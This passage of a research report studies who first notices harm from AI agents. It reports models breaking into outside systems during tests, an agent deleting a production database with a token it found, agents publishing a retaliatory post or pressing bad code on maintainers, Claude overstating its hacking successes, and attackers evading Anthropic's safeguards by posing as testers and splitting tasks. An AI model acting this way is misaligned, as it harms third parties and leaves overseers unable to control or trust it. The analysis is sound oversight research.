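Meta's incident became public through the press on August 6, when the technology publication The Information reported that one of Meta's models had exploited a security vulnerability. Irregular, a testing company that Anthropic had also used, had accidentally given the model internet access. Meta confirmed the report to Osmonbekov the same day (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). A spokesperson said the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other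 companies" and promised a full retrospective once Meta had all the facts.

That confirmation gave no date for the incident and did not explain how Meta found out, whose system was involved, or whether anyone had told the owner. Meta may have heard from Irregular. Anthropic had told Irregular about the misconfigured tests on July 27, and Irregular then began its own investigation, which could well have led it to check its work for other customers. But Meta could also have searched its own records after reading about OpenAI and Anthropic, or heard from the system's owner. Without the retrospective's account of these points, the case can't count as evidence for or against outside detection.

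Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps businesses manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback that the AI companies had taken so long to detect such behaviour and hadn't been monitoring it in real time. Her criticism may not apply to Meta, because it is unclear from Meta's statement whether the company was slow.

### How often the victims noticed

Well-known cases tend to feature alert outsiders because an incident that nobody notices doesn't become a story. The Demir and Hugging Face cases may therefore make outside detection look more dependable than it is. Anthropic's review avoids much of this problem because it started from the operator's transcripts and looked for every break-in, whether or not a victim had complained. In the only two cases where Anthropic reports having asked the victim, the victim didn't know about the break-in.

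These two cases show that an operator cannot treat the absence of complaints as a sign that its agents have harmed nobody. Anthropic received no complaints about the January break-in for at least six months. But two cases are too few to conclude that victims almost never notice, especially since the agents had picked easy targets.

Outsiders who detect harm do not always detect it quickly. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board for around six weeks, and researchers discovered this only months later.

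The victims in Anthropic's cases may have learned of the attacks partly because another company, Hugging Face, caught its intruders and disclosed the attack. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own and said so, and Anthropic then searched its records and began notifying those its models had attacked. OpenAI might have found its agents anyway, through the alert on its own network, but Anthropic looked for other victims because of the public disclosure about one. It made its first notifications two weeks after Hugging Face contained the attack. Anthropic's victims did not have to detect anything themselves, but they did need an operator that had kept its transcripts and was willing to search them. A small business running a deployed agent might not be such an operator.

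The table compares the incidents. The lag is for whichever party noticed first, and "operator" means OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI or Meta.

| Incident | First to notice | Lag | How the operator learned | How the affected party learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Under 2 days 10 hours | An alert about its own network after 8 days, then a match with Hugging Face's evidence after 9 | Its own security software |
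| Anthropic: Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, as far as is public | At least 6 months | Transcripts that its first search had missed | Anthropic told it |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 and the research model, April or later | Anthropic, as far as is public | Under 4 months | Its July review | Anthropic told both organisations |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5's package on PyPI, April or later | PyPI's automatic defences | Under an hour from the upload | Its July review | Anthropic told the security vendor |
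| AISI: Mythos 5 on GitHub, July | Demir, probably | Under 34.5 hours from the malicious code change | An alert about Tor traffic, about 3 days after the first unsanctioned action | Demir warned the developer |
| Meta, confirmed in August | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

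## Who notices when agents in everyday use cause harm?

Who notices depends largely on the kind of harm. In well-documented cases from 2026, strangers noticed when an agent publicly insulted one of them or meddled with their project, and a company noticed when its own agent deleted its data. Developers have sometimes been the first to notice criminals and spies using their models to break into other people's systems, because they look for such attacks and the victims often can't see them.

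As far as the public record shows, none of these agents was being tested. Some were meant to do useful work, and others helped criminals or spies steal data. Nobody has established what the person behind the Fedora agent wanted.

### An agent that sent its victim the link

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and this one looked like the work of an AI. Willison (2026) noticed crustacean emoji in the account's profile, a sign that it ran on OpenClaw, software for running an AI agent on one's own machine. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, answered the rejection with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

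Shambaugh didn't have to detect anything, because the agent had put the link in a discussion he was taking part in. He already knew it was an AI, but he didn't know whose it was. In his second post under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that the agent was still active on GitHub, that nobody had claimed it, and that there was no way to trace the person behind it.

That person eventually came forward anonymously. In a later post, copied on Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh relays the operator's explanation that the agent was a social experiment to find out whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

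Shambaugh noticed the attack almost at once, but the agent kept running for six days after publishing it, and the operator did not explain why. Perhaps nobody was watching the agent, or the operator had seen the post and didn't mind. Shambaugh also thought it possible that a human had told the agent to retaliate, in which case the operator knew about the harm before he did.

Shambaugh also had to persuade other people. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where readers had gone straight to its blog. Then the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about the affair that attributed to him words he had never written. He spotted the false quotations himself, and Ars Technica later admitted that AI had fabricated them. A misquoted person is well placed to catch the error, since other readers have no particular reason to doubt the quotation.

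### An agent that passed for a keen newcomer

The agent in the Fedora project was much harder to spot. Fedora is a free, Linux-based operating system that anyone can help fix. On May 27, 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on its quality assurance, wrote to two of the project's mailing lists about a contributor's account that an unsupervised AI agent seemed to be using. The news site LWN reported in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) that the agent had reassigned bugs, made up useless replies and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer.

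The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to itself, although it had no power to fix them in Fedora. It dismissed some reports with comments that more or less repeated what the reporter had written. In another case it confidently blamed a computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver, advice that Williamson considered difficult and potentially problematic. When a maintainer objected to one of its incorrect fixes for Anaconda, it kept justifying the fix until the maintainer gave in.

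Williamson went through the account's history and gave two dates for the first suspicious change, April 7 and April 27, so the agent had been active for either 50 or 30 days when he raised the alarm. It had begun assigning bugs to itself on May 12. The Context (2026) adds that a version of Anaconda containing the agent's code came out on May 26, the day before Williamson's message, and that the developers didn't remove the code until June 2.

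The Context credits the rescue to one alert person who rechecked entries one by one. This is fair, though Williamson wrote that the matter had come to his attention that morning, so somebody may have tipped him off. Others had also partly noticed the problem. A member of the Anaconda team wrote that they had spent a lot of time reviewing what looked like the work of an eager new contributor. The replies had started to seem a bit weird, but each was still plausible. The pattern was much easier to see in the account's whole history than in any single reply.

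#### Why nobody could say who ran it

Williamson addressed his message to the account's owner, assuming that the owner ran the agent. A reply came within an hour and a half, saying that someone had stolen the owner's credentials and that the owner had not been running the agent. But the emails did not read like the owner's earlier ones, and Williamson suspected that an AI had helped to write them. He listed three possibilities: the owner was telling the truth, the owner had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled the owner's email. Williamson said he didn't know which was right and didn't feel qualified to decide.

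It was unclear whether the account's owner was the agent's operator or one of its victims. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges and cleaned up, and LWN described the motive as still a mystery. Shambaugh had dealt with an agent that had no visible owner. Williamson had a real name and an email address but still couldn't establish who was responsible.

He found nothing that looked outright malicious. The Anaconda developer was less reassured and compared the episode to the attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool, in which a newcomer built trust through helpful changes before secretly adding a backdoor. The early stage of such an attack could look much like this agent's work, so reviewers may notice an agent without being able to tell whether it is dangerous.

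### A company whose own agent deleted its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent, made by the software company Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system. The agent hit a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups kept in the same volume were gone.

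PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Three groups of people needed to know, and they found out at different times:

- The operator, PocketOS, knew within ten minutes, because by then Crane had already written to Railway's chief executive publicly on X. He doesn't describe how he noticed, but a missing production database is hard to overlook.
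- The rental companies knew by Saturday morning at the latest. People were arriving to pick up cars, and staff had no record of who they were, because the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane doesn't say when he first told them.
- It isn't clear when Anthropic found out. Crane mentions no alert from Anthropic or Cursor. The developer may well have learned of the deletion from his post or from the press coverage.

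Crane could easily trace the harm to the agent. He had the command, and when he questioned the agent, it listed the rules it had broken. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of them, but here there was little doubt about what it had done. The rental companies had neither the command nor the agent's reply. If Crane had kept quiet, a rental clerk would have seen missing bookings and assumed that the software had a bug.

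Railway carried out the deletion without noticing anything wrong. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the request came with valid credentials, so Railway's system treated it like any other. Railway later recovered all the data from separate disaster backups, which the deletion had made look unavailable. It now holds deletions requested this way for 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

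PocketOS had a strong incentive to admit what had happened, since its customers were left without their bookings. PC Gamer quotes Crane telling critics that his company's mistake was to have a production key on its computer, and that he had been up for two days helping customers get back online. An operator whose agent damages only a stranger's data is under less pressure to disclose it.

The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as the deployer, which matches its role as operator, so this case counts as outside detection only relative to the developer.

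### Break-ins that Anthropic noticed through its own monitoring

When someone deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime, the operator knows about the harm from the start. The developer and the victim may not find out, and in several cases the developer seems to have learned of it before the victim did.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the important steps.

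The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked harmless by itself. These tactics worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but its sustained nature eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, worked with the authorities, and notified affected organisations "as appropriate".

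Spies try to stay unseen, so at least some of the victims probably first heard of the attack from Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't say when the attacks began, how many organisations it warned, or whether any of them already knew, so the detection lag is unknown.

Anthropic also found that Claude frequently exaggerated its successes, for example by reporting that it had obtained credentials that did not work. A developer who relies on an agent's records may therefore warn an organisation about a break-in that never happened. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets. The target's own logs can help establish whether a break-in occurred, which is one reason for a developer to contact the target before being certain.

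#### Later cases, and who received a warning

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of these suspected affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Those customers could hardly have seen the theft themselves, because it happened on the provider's systems. Anthropic banned the accounts and writes that it engaged victims, authorities and industry partners to deal with the threat.

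A Russian espionage group worked hard to keep its victims from noticing its attacks. It suppressed the read receipts when it copied their WhatsApp conversations, and some of its malware stopped their computers from receiving security updates. If a security product recognised one of the group's tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic could see part of this from the inside, but Microsoft had also seen some of the group's activity and had published a report in July on a method the group used to attack hotel guests over WiFi.

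It is less clear who got a warning. One Chinese-speaking group took students' personal data from an education technology company, among other thefts. In its account of this case, Anthropic mentions bans and extra monitoring but doesn't say whether it contacted the company. It may have done so, directly or through others, since it says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" in each case. Whether the company was told matters a good deal to the students whose data the group took.

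Developers may see propaganda even earlier, while someone is still producing it. Anthropic shut down an account that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which had attracted little visible interest. Once such material leaves Claude, however, Anthropic depends on public reporting and data from other platforms to find out what happened to it.

### Where the monitoring was late or missed the attack

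A developer can notice an attack before the victim does and still be too late to prevent the harm. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Affiliates also stole a victim's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to an AI company, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such activity appears to Anthropic to come from the customer who owns the key. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign and got into at least 14 organisations.

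Sometimes a developer learns of harm only when an outsider reports it. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that investigates Russian influence. The operation used Claude mainly to write and plan, so it isn't a typical agent case, but it escaped monitoring by Anthropic, which also monitors how Claude is used as an agent.

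The missed break-in at several Mexican government bodies was more serious. The security company Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude to get into the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state and local bodies, and that Claude had executed thousands of commands. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026), Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests Anthropic had not stopped the hacker before Gambit came forward. Gambit's discovery was partly luck, because the hacker had left conversations with Claude accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government*.

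Even after the news was public, some of the supposed victims found no sign of a break-in. gu-log's *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026) reports that the tax authority checked its logs and found no evidence of a breach, and that the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco said only federal systems had been hit. Either Gambit overstated what the hacker achieved, or these organisations missed the breach both when it happened and again after the news came out. Claude tends to invent successes, so evidence from its conversations should be treated with some caution. But a search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that no breach occurred, since an intruder with a valid password is hard to spot.

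Anthropic's own reports can't show how often its monitoring misses an attack, because they cover only the most notable cases it has disrupted. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the same limitation. It classifies the techniques used by people whose accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, so it is useful for learning how known attackers work but doesn't cover those Anthropic missed.

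### Why different people notice different harms

| Harm | First to notice, as far as is public | How the developer learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack on Shambaugh's reputation | Shambaugh, almost at once | Not stated; several providers' models were involved |
| Bad bug reports and code in Fedora | People in the project, after 30 or 50 days | Not stated |
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | PocketOS, within ten minutes | Probably from Crane's post or the press |
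| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic, after an unknown time | Its own monitoring |
| Data theft by ShinyHunters affiliates | Probably Anthropic in some cases | Its own monitoring |
| Break-ins at Mexican government bodies | Gambit | Gambit's findings |

Much of the difference comes from whether the person harmed can see the harm. An insult has to be read to have an effect, and a business that needs a database can't operate once it is deleted. Stolen data is usually still where it was, so the victim has to notice the intruder instead. Extortion starts out hidden and becomes obvious when the criminal asks for money. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* summarises a 2025 campaign in which a criminal used Claude Code both to steal data and to extort its owners. Those victims would eventually have found out without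 Anthropic's help, but too late to protect the data.

The developer also needs records of what the agent did. Anthropic could investigate the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests went through its servers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the model's developer gets no such records and can't detect anything. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several providers, so each provider had only part of the record. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in the espionage case, where it could see only the group's use of Claude. Attackers who learn that hosted models are monitored have a reason to switch to models that aren't, so developers' share of detections could fall even if their monitoring improves.

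After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers, automated systems that flag suspicious use, to recognise more kinds of cyberattack. But deleting a storage volume isn't an attack, and programmers do it routinely. Sustained activity exposed the spies, whereas PocketOS's agent deleted the volume in a single request. To recognise the deletion as harmful, a monitor would have had to determine that nobody had asked for it and that the volume held live data.

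According to Crane, the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so a monitor that compared its actions with its instructions might have caught the violation. To prevent the harm, though, the monitor would have had to block the request before it went out. PocketOS would have learned little from an alert sent to Anthropic a minute later, because it was about to discover the problem anyway.

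Such an alert would be more useful when an agent makes a subtle mistake on a stranger's system, because both the operator and the stranger may miss it. But a monitor trained to catch criminals would probably classify that as ordinary work too. The Fedora agent is the closest known case, and it continued for at least a month even though it was working in public, on a project whose members review one another's changes.

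## How often are outside parties first to notice, as far as incident databases can tell?

Incident databases don't show how often outside parties notice first, because none of the main ones appears to record who noticed an incident first. Most of them collect news stories, so an incident usually has to be covered in the press before it is included. The closest figure is for who told the public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a University of Waterloo study of 202 AI incidents, found that AI developers and the organisations using their systems did so in only about 5% of cases.

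That figure could mean that outsiders notice nearly everything, or that operators notice most incidents but don't disclose them. The public record would look much the same in either case.

### How the news-based databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database depends on people sending in reports, mostly news articles, which its editors check and group into incidents. The leaderboard on the database's *About* page credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. Anonymous contributors have added 156, and the next named person has added 93. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what one person comes across.

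In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 962 incidents the database held in March 2025. They warn that the press prefers surprising or controversial incidents, that only a small fraction of what it covers is submitted, and that almost all of those articles are in English. Each entry names the alleged developer, the deployer, the people harmed and whoever submitted the reports. Submitters have usually just read about the harm in the news, so they shouldn't be counted as the people who noticed it.

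The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository works in much the same way. The public submits cases, mostly from the news and trade press, and editors review them. Its categories cover matters such as the sector affected and the impact, but the Waterloo researchers had to read the reports to work out who had revealed each incident.

The OECD monitor, which groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards, is much larger than the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC. *Whose Risks Count?* merged all three collections in September 2026, after removing OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

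MIT runs a tracker that is sometimes listed alongside these databases, but it has no cases of its own. It uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by features such as cause, intent and severity. The model classifies only 2% of the incidents as having happened before deployment. The share may be low because little goes wrong during testing, or because, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest, outsiders rarely hear about problems in testing unless the company tells them.

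#### What the dates can and cannot show

The merged data include the date the harm began for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents, slightly under half. *Whose Risks Count?* found a median gap of 117 days between that date and the date under which a database listed the incident, where both were available. For the middle half of these incidents, the gap ranged from 5 to 485 days.

This gap runs from the first harm to the listing date, so it can include the time it took someone to notice the harm, work out that AI was involved and interest a journalist. It therefore doesn't measure detection lag alone. A victim could have noticed on the first day and spent the other 116 days trying to get somebody to listen.

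The study's unusually detailed instructions for labelling incidents cover who provided and deployed the system, who suffered, what kind of harm it was, when it began and whether a human could have intervened, but not who noticed. The language models doing the labelling also must not use the date of a first report or complaint as the date the harm began. This rule is sensible because people often complain long after the harm starts. But the instructions have no separate label for the date of the complaint, which may be the best evidence of when somebody noticed.

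### Two collections that rely less on the news

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalogue of 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. They come from three places:

- 18 are from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR ran the agents, so it was the operator.
- 24 are from public documents, all published by the companies that developed the models. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, supplied 21, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. METR believes most of these happened during real use.
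- Two are from companies that shared them in confidence.

Somebody who found a stranger's agent on their server would have had no obvious way to get the incident into this catalogue, except by telling a company that then wrote about it. A count based on the catalogue would therefore probably show close to zero incidents detected by outside parties.

The catalogue isn't complete even for METR's own tests. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and included only the cases it found most interesting after a quick review. METR also notes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in a company's report. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

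Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for incidents on the social network X instead. Scheming here means that an AI covertly pursues goals its users or developers didn't intend. The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only unwanted, such as deleting files against instructions. They narrowed down the posts in four steps:

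1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 according to how strong the evidence was, and 895 scored at least 5.
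4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

The monthly number rose from 65 at the start to 319 at the end. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores matched the human reviewers' agreed scores slightly better than the two reviewers had matched each other. Some of the 698 may still be fake or exaggerated, because anyone can doctor a screenshot and the researchers relied mainly on the model to give implausible posts lower scores.

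The study doesn't count who noticed first, and its method favours harms that operators notice. Most of its evidence is transcripts people posted of their conversations with AI systems. The person with the transcript is usually the operator, and a stranger harmed by the same agent would have none to post. But nearly all the people who posted are outsiders to the developer.

The agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, the highest-scoring incident at 8 out of 9, was an exception. Shambaugh noticed the attack because the agent published it. So even a search designed around transcripts found an outsider's case when the outsider had evidence to show.

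| Collection | Incidents | Whose discoveries are most likely to appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | 2,872 combined | People who talk to the press or whom the press finds |
| OECD monitor | 6,129 more | The same |
| MIT tracker | None of its own | The same as in the AI Incident Database |
| METR catalogue | 44 | Developers and testers |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | People running agents who post on X |

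The proportion of outsiders in each collection is therefore largely a result of where its compilers looked.

### Who told the public

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, the Waterloo study, comes closest to recording who noticed. It covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC, dated 2023 and 2024, and records who first revealed each one to the public. The counts add up to more than 202 because some incidents had several sources.

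| Who revealed the incident | Incidents | Share of 202 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other public bodies | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations using the AI | 4 | 2% |
| Platforms and other holders of large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
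| Ethical hackers | 2 | 1% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

The person who reveals an incident often isn't the one who noticed it. A journalist usually hears about it from someone else, and the police may investigate because a victim has complained. When a whistleblower speaks up, at least one person inside the organisation already knew. In Anthropic's espionage case, the company both noticed the attack and disclosed it. If it had stopped the attackers quietly and a newspaper had found out a year later, the same detection would count as a media disclosure.

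In 78 of the 202 cases (39%), the problem was fake content, impersonation or sexual images made without consent. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate knows about it from the start, so it makes little sense to ask whether the operator detected it. These cases inflate the share revealed by victims and the authorities, but they provide little evidence about how people notice when an agent harms a stranger by accident. The study also predates most of the well-documented agent incidents.

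#### Why a company's response is weak evidence

Since the beginning of 2023, the AI Incident Database has tagged responses from the developers and deployers it names. On its *Submitting Incident Responses* page, it invites them to explain what caused an incident and what they have done about it. According to Richards and colleagues, only 5.8% of new incidents had a response after tagging began.

Even this figure overstates how often companies come forward. The researchers read the 163 reports tagged as responses, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers, and others quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator. Only five were official statements a developer or deployer made on its own initiative.

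Even a genuine response doesn't show who noticed first. A company could publish the same statement whether it had known about the problem for months or read about it in the paper that morning. We therefore can't use the 5.8% as the share of incidents that companies noticed first, or the remaining 94.2% as the share that outsiders did.

Financial filings give a similarly low number. Of the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the companies reported 33 (1.7%) in their filings. But the filings are for investors, so a company may leave out an incident that is too small to affect its share price. It may also have announced the incident elsewhere.

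McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would contribute their own incidents, but eight years later few do. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives a plausible reason: a written account of how a product harmed someone helps engineers, but it also helps the victim's lawyers, who may be able to obtain it in court.

Companies collect complaints, bug reports and records of flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These records probably hold some of the best evidence of who noticed first. A complaint from a stranger has a sender and a date, and the company could compare that date with the date of its own first alert. Researchers who work from public databases can't make that comparison.

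### How the same public record can hide different answers

In an invented example, AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year. Operators notice 60% of them and outside parties notice 20%. Operators are equally likely to notice an incident whether or not an outside party does.

Outsiders notice 200 incidents. Operators notice 60% of those, or 120, plus 480 that outsiders miss. Between them, they notice 680 of the 1,000 incidents and miss the other 320.

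Suppose outsiders notice 200 incidents and operators alone notice another 480. If everything outsiders notice becomes public, but operators publish only 24 (5%) of the incidents they alone noticed, the public record contains 224 incidents. Outsiders noticed 89% of those, but only 29% of the 680 incidents that anybody noticed.

The share in the public record depends heavily on how much operators publish:

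| Share of operator-only incidents that operators publish | Incidents in the public record | Share that an outsider noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 200 | 100% |
| 5% | 224 | 89% |
| 10% | 248 | 81% |
| 25% | 320 | 63% |
| 50% | 440 | 45% |
| 100% | 680 | 29% |

Everyone's ability to notice incidents is the same in the top and bottom rows. If a new law made operators publish more, outside detection would appear to fall sharply, even if outsiders noticed as many incidents as before.

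Let *a* be the share of incidents that operators notice, *b* the share that outsiders notice, and *p* the share of operator-only incidents that operators publish. Outsiders' share of the public record is *b* / (*b* + *a*(1 − *b*)*p*). Their share of all noticed incidents is the same expression without the *p*. A database can provide the first share, but deriving the second from it requires *p*, which nobody outside the companies knows. Estimating *p* would require knowing how many incidents operators noticed but did not publish.

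The size of the database doesn't help either. Here are two imaginary worlds that produce exactly the same public record:

| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 400 |
| Operators notice | 600 | 240 |
| Outsiders notice | 200 | 200 |
| Both notice | 120 | 120 |
| Only operators notice | 480 | 120 |
| Operators publish | 24 (5%) | 24 (20%) |
| Public record | 224 | 224 |
| Outsiders' share of the public record | 89% | 89% |
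| Outsiders' share of all noticed incidents | 29% | 63% |
| Nobody notices | 320 | 80 |

Even someone who read every entry in the database could not tell whether outsiders are a useful supplement to operators' own monitoring (World A) or the main way that anyone finds out about harm (World B).

#### What the example leaves out

Knowing that an outsider noticed an incident also doesn't establish that the outsider noticed first. In World A, both groups noticed 120 of the incidents. If the operator was always quicker in those cases, outsiders were first in only 80 incidents, which is 12% of all noticed incidents and 36% of the public record. If outsiders were always quicker, they were first in 200, or 29% of all noticed incidents and 89% of the public record. Even with that total of 200, a researcher would need to know when each group noticed to work out how often outsiders were first.

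The assumption that everything outsiders notice becomes public is too strong. A clerk who finds a strange change to an order may correct it without reporting it. If only half of the outsiders' discoveries in World A became public, their share of the record would fall from 89% to about 81%. If their discoveries became public at the operators' rate of 5%, the record would hold 34 incidents, and outsiders would have noticed 10 of them, or 29%, which is the true share. The distortion comes from the difference between the two publication rates, so even a very incomplete record can give the right share if the rates are equal.

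The difference probably favours outsiders, because victims and bystanders have less to lose by talking and the news-based databases get most of their cases from people who talk. But some victims stay silent for reasons such as embarrassment about a weak password, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The number of incidents that nobody notices is also uncertain. It is 320 in World A because operators and outsiders notice incidents independently. It would be 400 if outsiders noticed only incidents that operators had also caught, and 200 if they noticed only incidents that operators had missed.

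### Can the overlap between lists reveal the missing cases?

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating how many cases are missing from every list. Ecologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List B then contains 12 of the 40 incidents on list A, or 30%. If list B also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 100. In general, the estimated total is the size of one list times the size of the other, divided by the number of incidents on both, here 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 are on neither.

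The estimate's weak point is its assumption that list B contains 30% of all incidents because it contains 30% of list A. This holds only if an incident on list A is as likely as any other to be on list B. If the two editors read the same newspapers, their lists will overlap too much. With 24 incidents in common instead of 12, the estimate drops to 50, and only four incidents seem to be missing from both lists, even if the true total is still 100. If the lists draw on different sources, they will overlap too little, and the estimate will be too high. With four incidents in common, it rises to 300.

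AI incident databases have both problems. The MIT tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would suggest that no incidents are missing. The databases built from news also share many of their articles, and *Whose Risks Count?* could match some of their records because they linked to the same web page.

The Waterloo researchers chose AIAAIC partly because they found in 2024 that it included most of the AI incidents in the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Yet in the merged data from 2026, more than two-thirds of the incidents came only from the OECD monitor. Both findings may be right, since they are two years apart and the researchers selected incidents differently. But a capture-recapture estimate would suggest that few incidents were missing if it were based on the first finding, and a great many if it were based on the second.

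The method also depends on recognising when two records describe the same incident. *Whose Risks Count?* instructed its language model to keep records apart when in doubt, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. That is reasonable for building a collection, but in a capture-recapture estimate every missed match reduces the overlap and raises the estimated number of unseen incidents.

Comparing the posts on X with the AI Incident Database would probably give a very high estimate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database systematically under-represents the kind of incident they were looking for, and they argue that newspapers have little interest in technical mishaps in which nobody dies. Any small overlap between the two sources would then be partly due to programmers and journalists reporting different kinds of incidents.

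#### What happens when some incidents are easier to notice

Comparing operators' complete private records with everything outsiders noticed would give the correct total in World A (600 × 200 / 120 = 1,000), but only because the example assumes that the two groups notice incidents independently. Real incidents differ in how visible they are, so both groups tend to notice the same ones, such as a deleted database, and may both miss others, such as a copied password.

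Suppose half of the 1,000 incidents are obvious and half are subtle. Operators still notice 600 and outsiders still notice 200, but both groups mostly notice the obvious ones:

| | Incidents | Operators notice | Outsiders notice | Both notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 500 | 450 | 180 | 162 |
| Subtle | 500 | 150 | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 168 |

The estimate is now 600 × 200 / 168, or about 714. Somebody noticed 632 of the incidents, so the calculation suggests that about 82 went unnoticed, when the true number is 368. The two lists overlapped too much because the same incidents caught everyone's attention, even though the operators and outsiders didn't talk to each other or read the same news.

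If a researcher could sort the incidents in this example into obvious and subtle ones, a separate estimate for each group would be correct. Real incidents are harder to sort because the subtle ones that nobody noticed are missing from the data. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between the lists, but they still have to make assumptions about the incidents that appear on none of them.

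### What a database would have to record

An incident database would need at least three more fields to count how often outsiders notice first. The earlier example of the wholesaler, whose agent tampered with a supplier's deliveries, shows what an entry would look like.

| Field | Entry in the wholesaler example | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First detector | The supplier, an affected party | Counting how often outsiders notice first |
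| Date of detection | March 5 | Calculating the detection lag, if the date of the first harmful act is also known |
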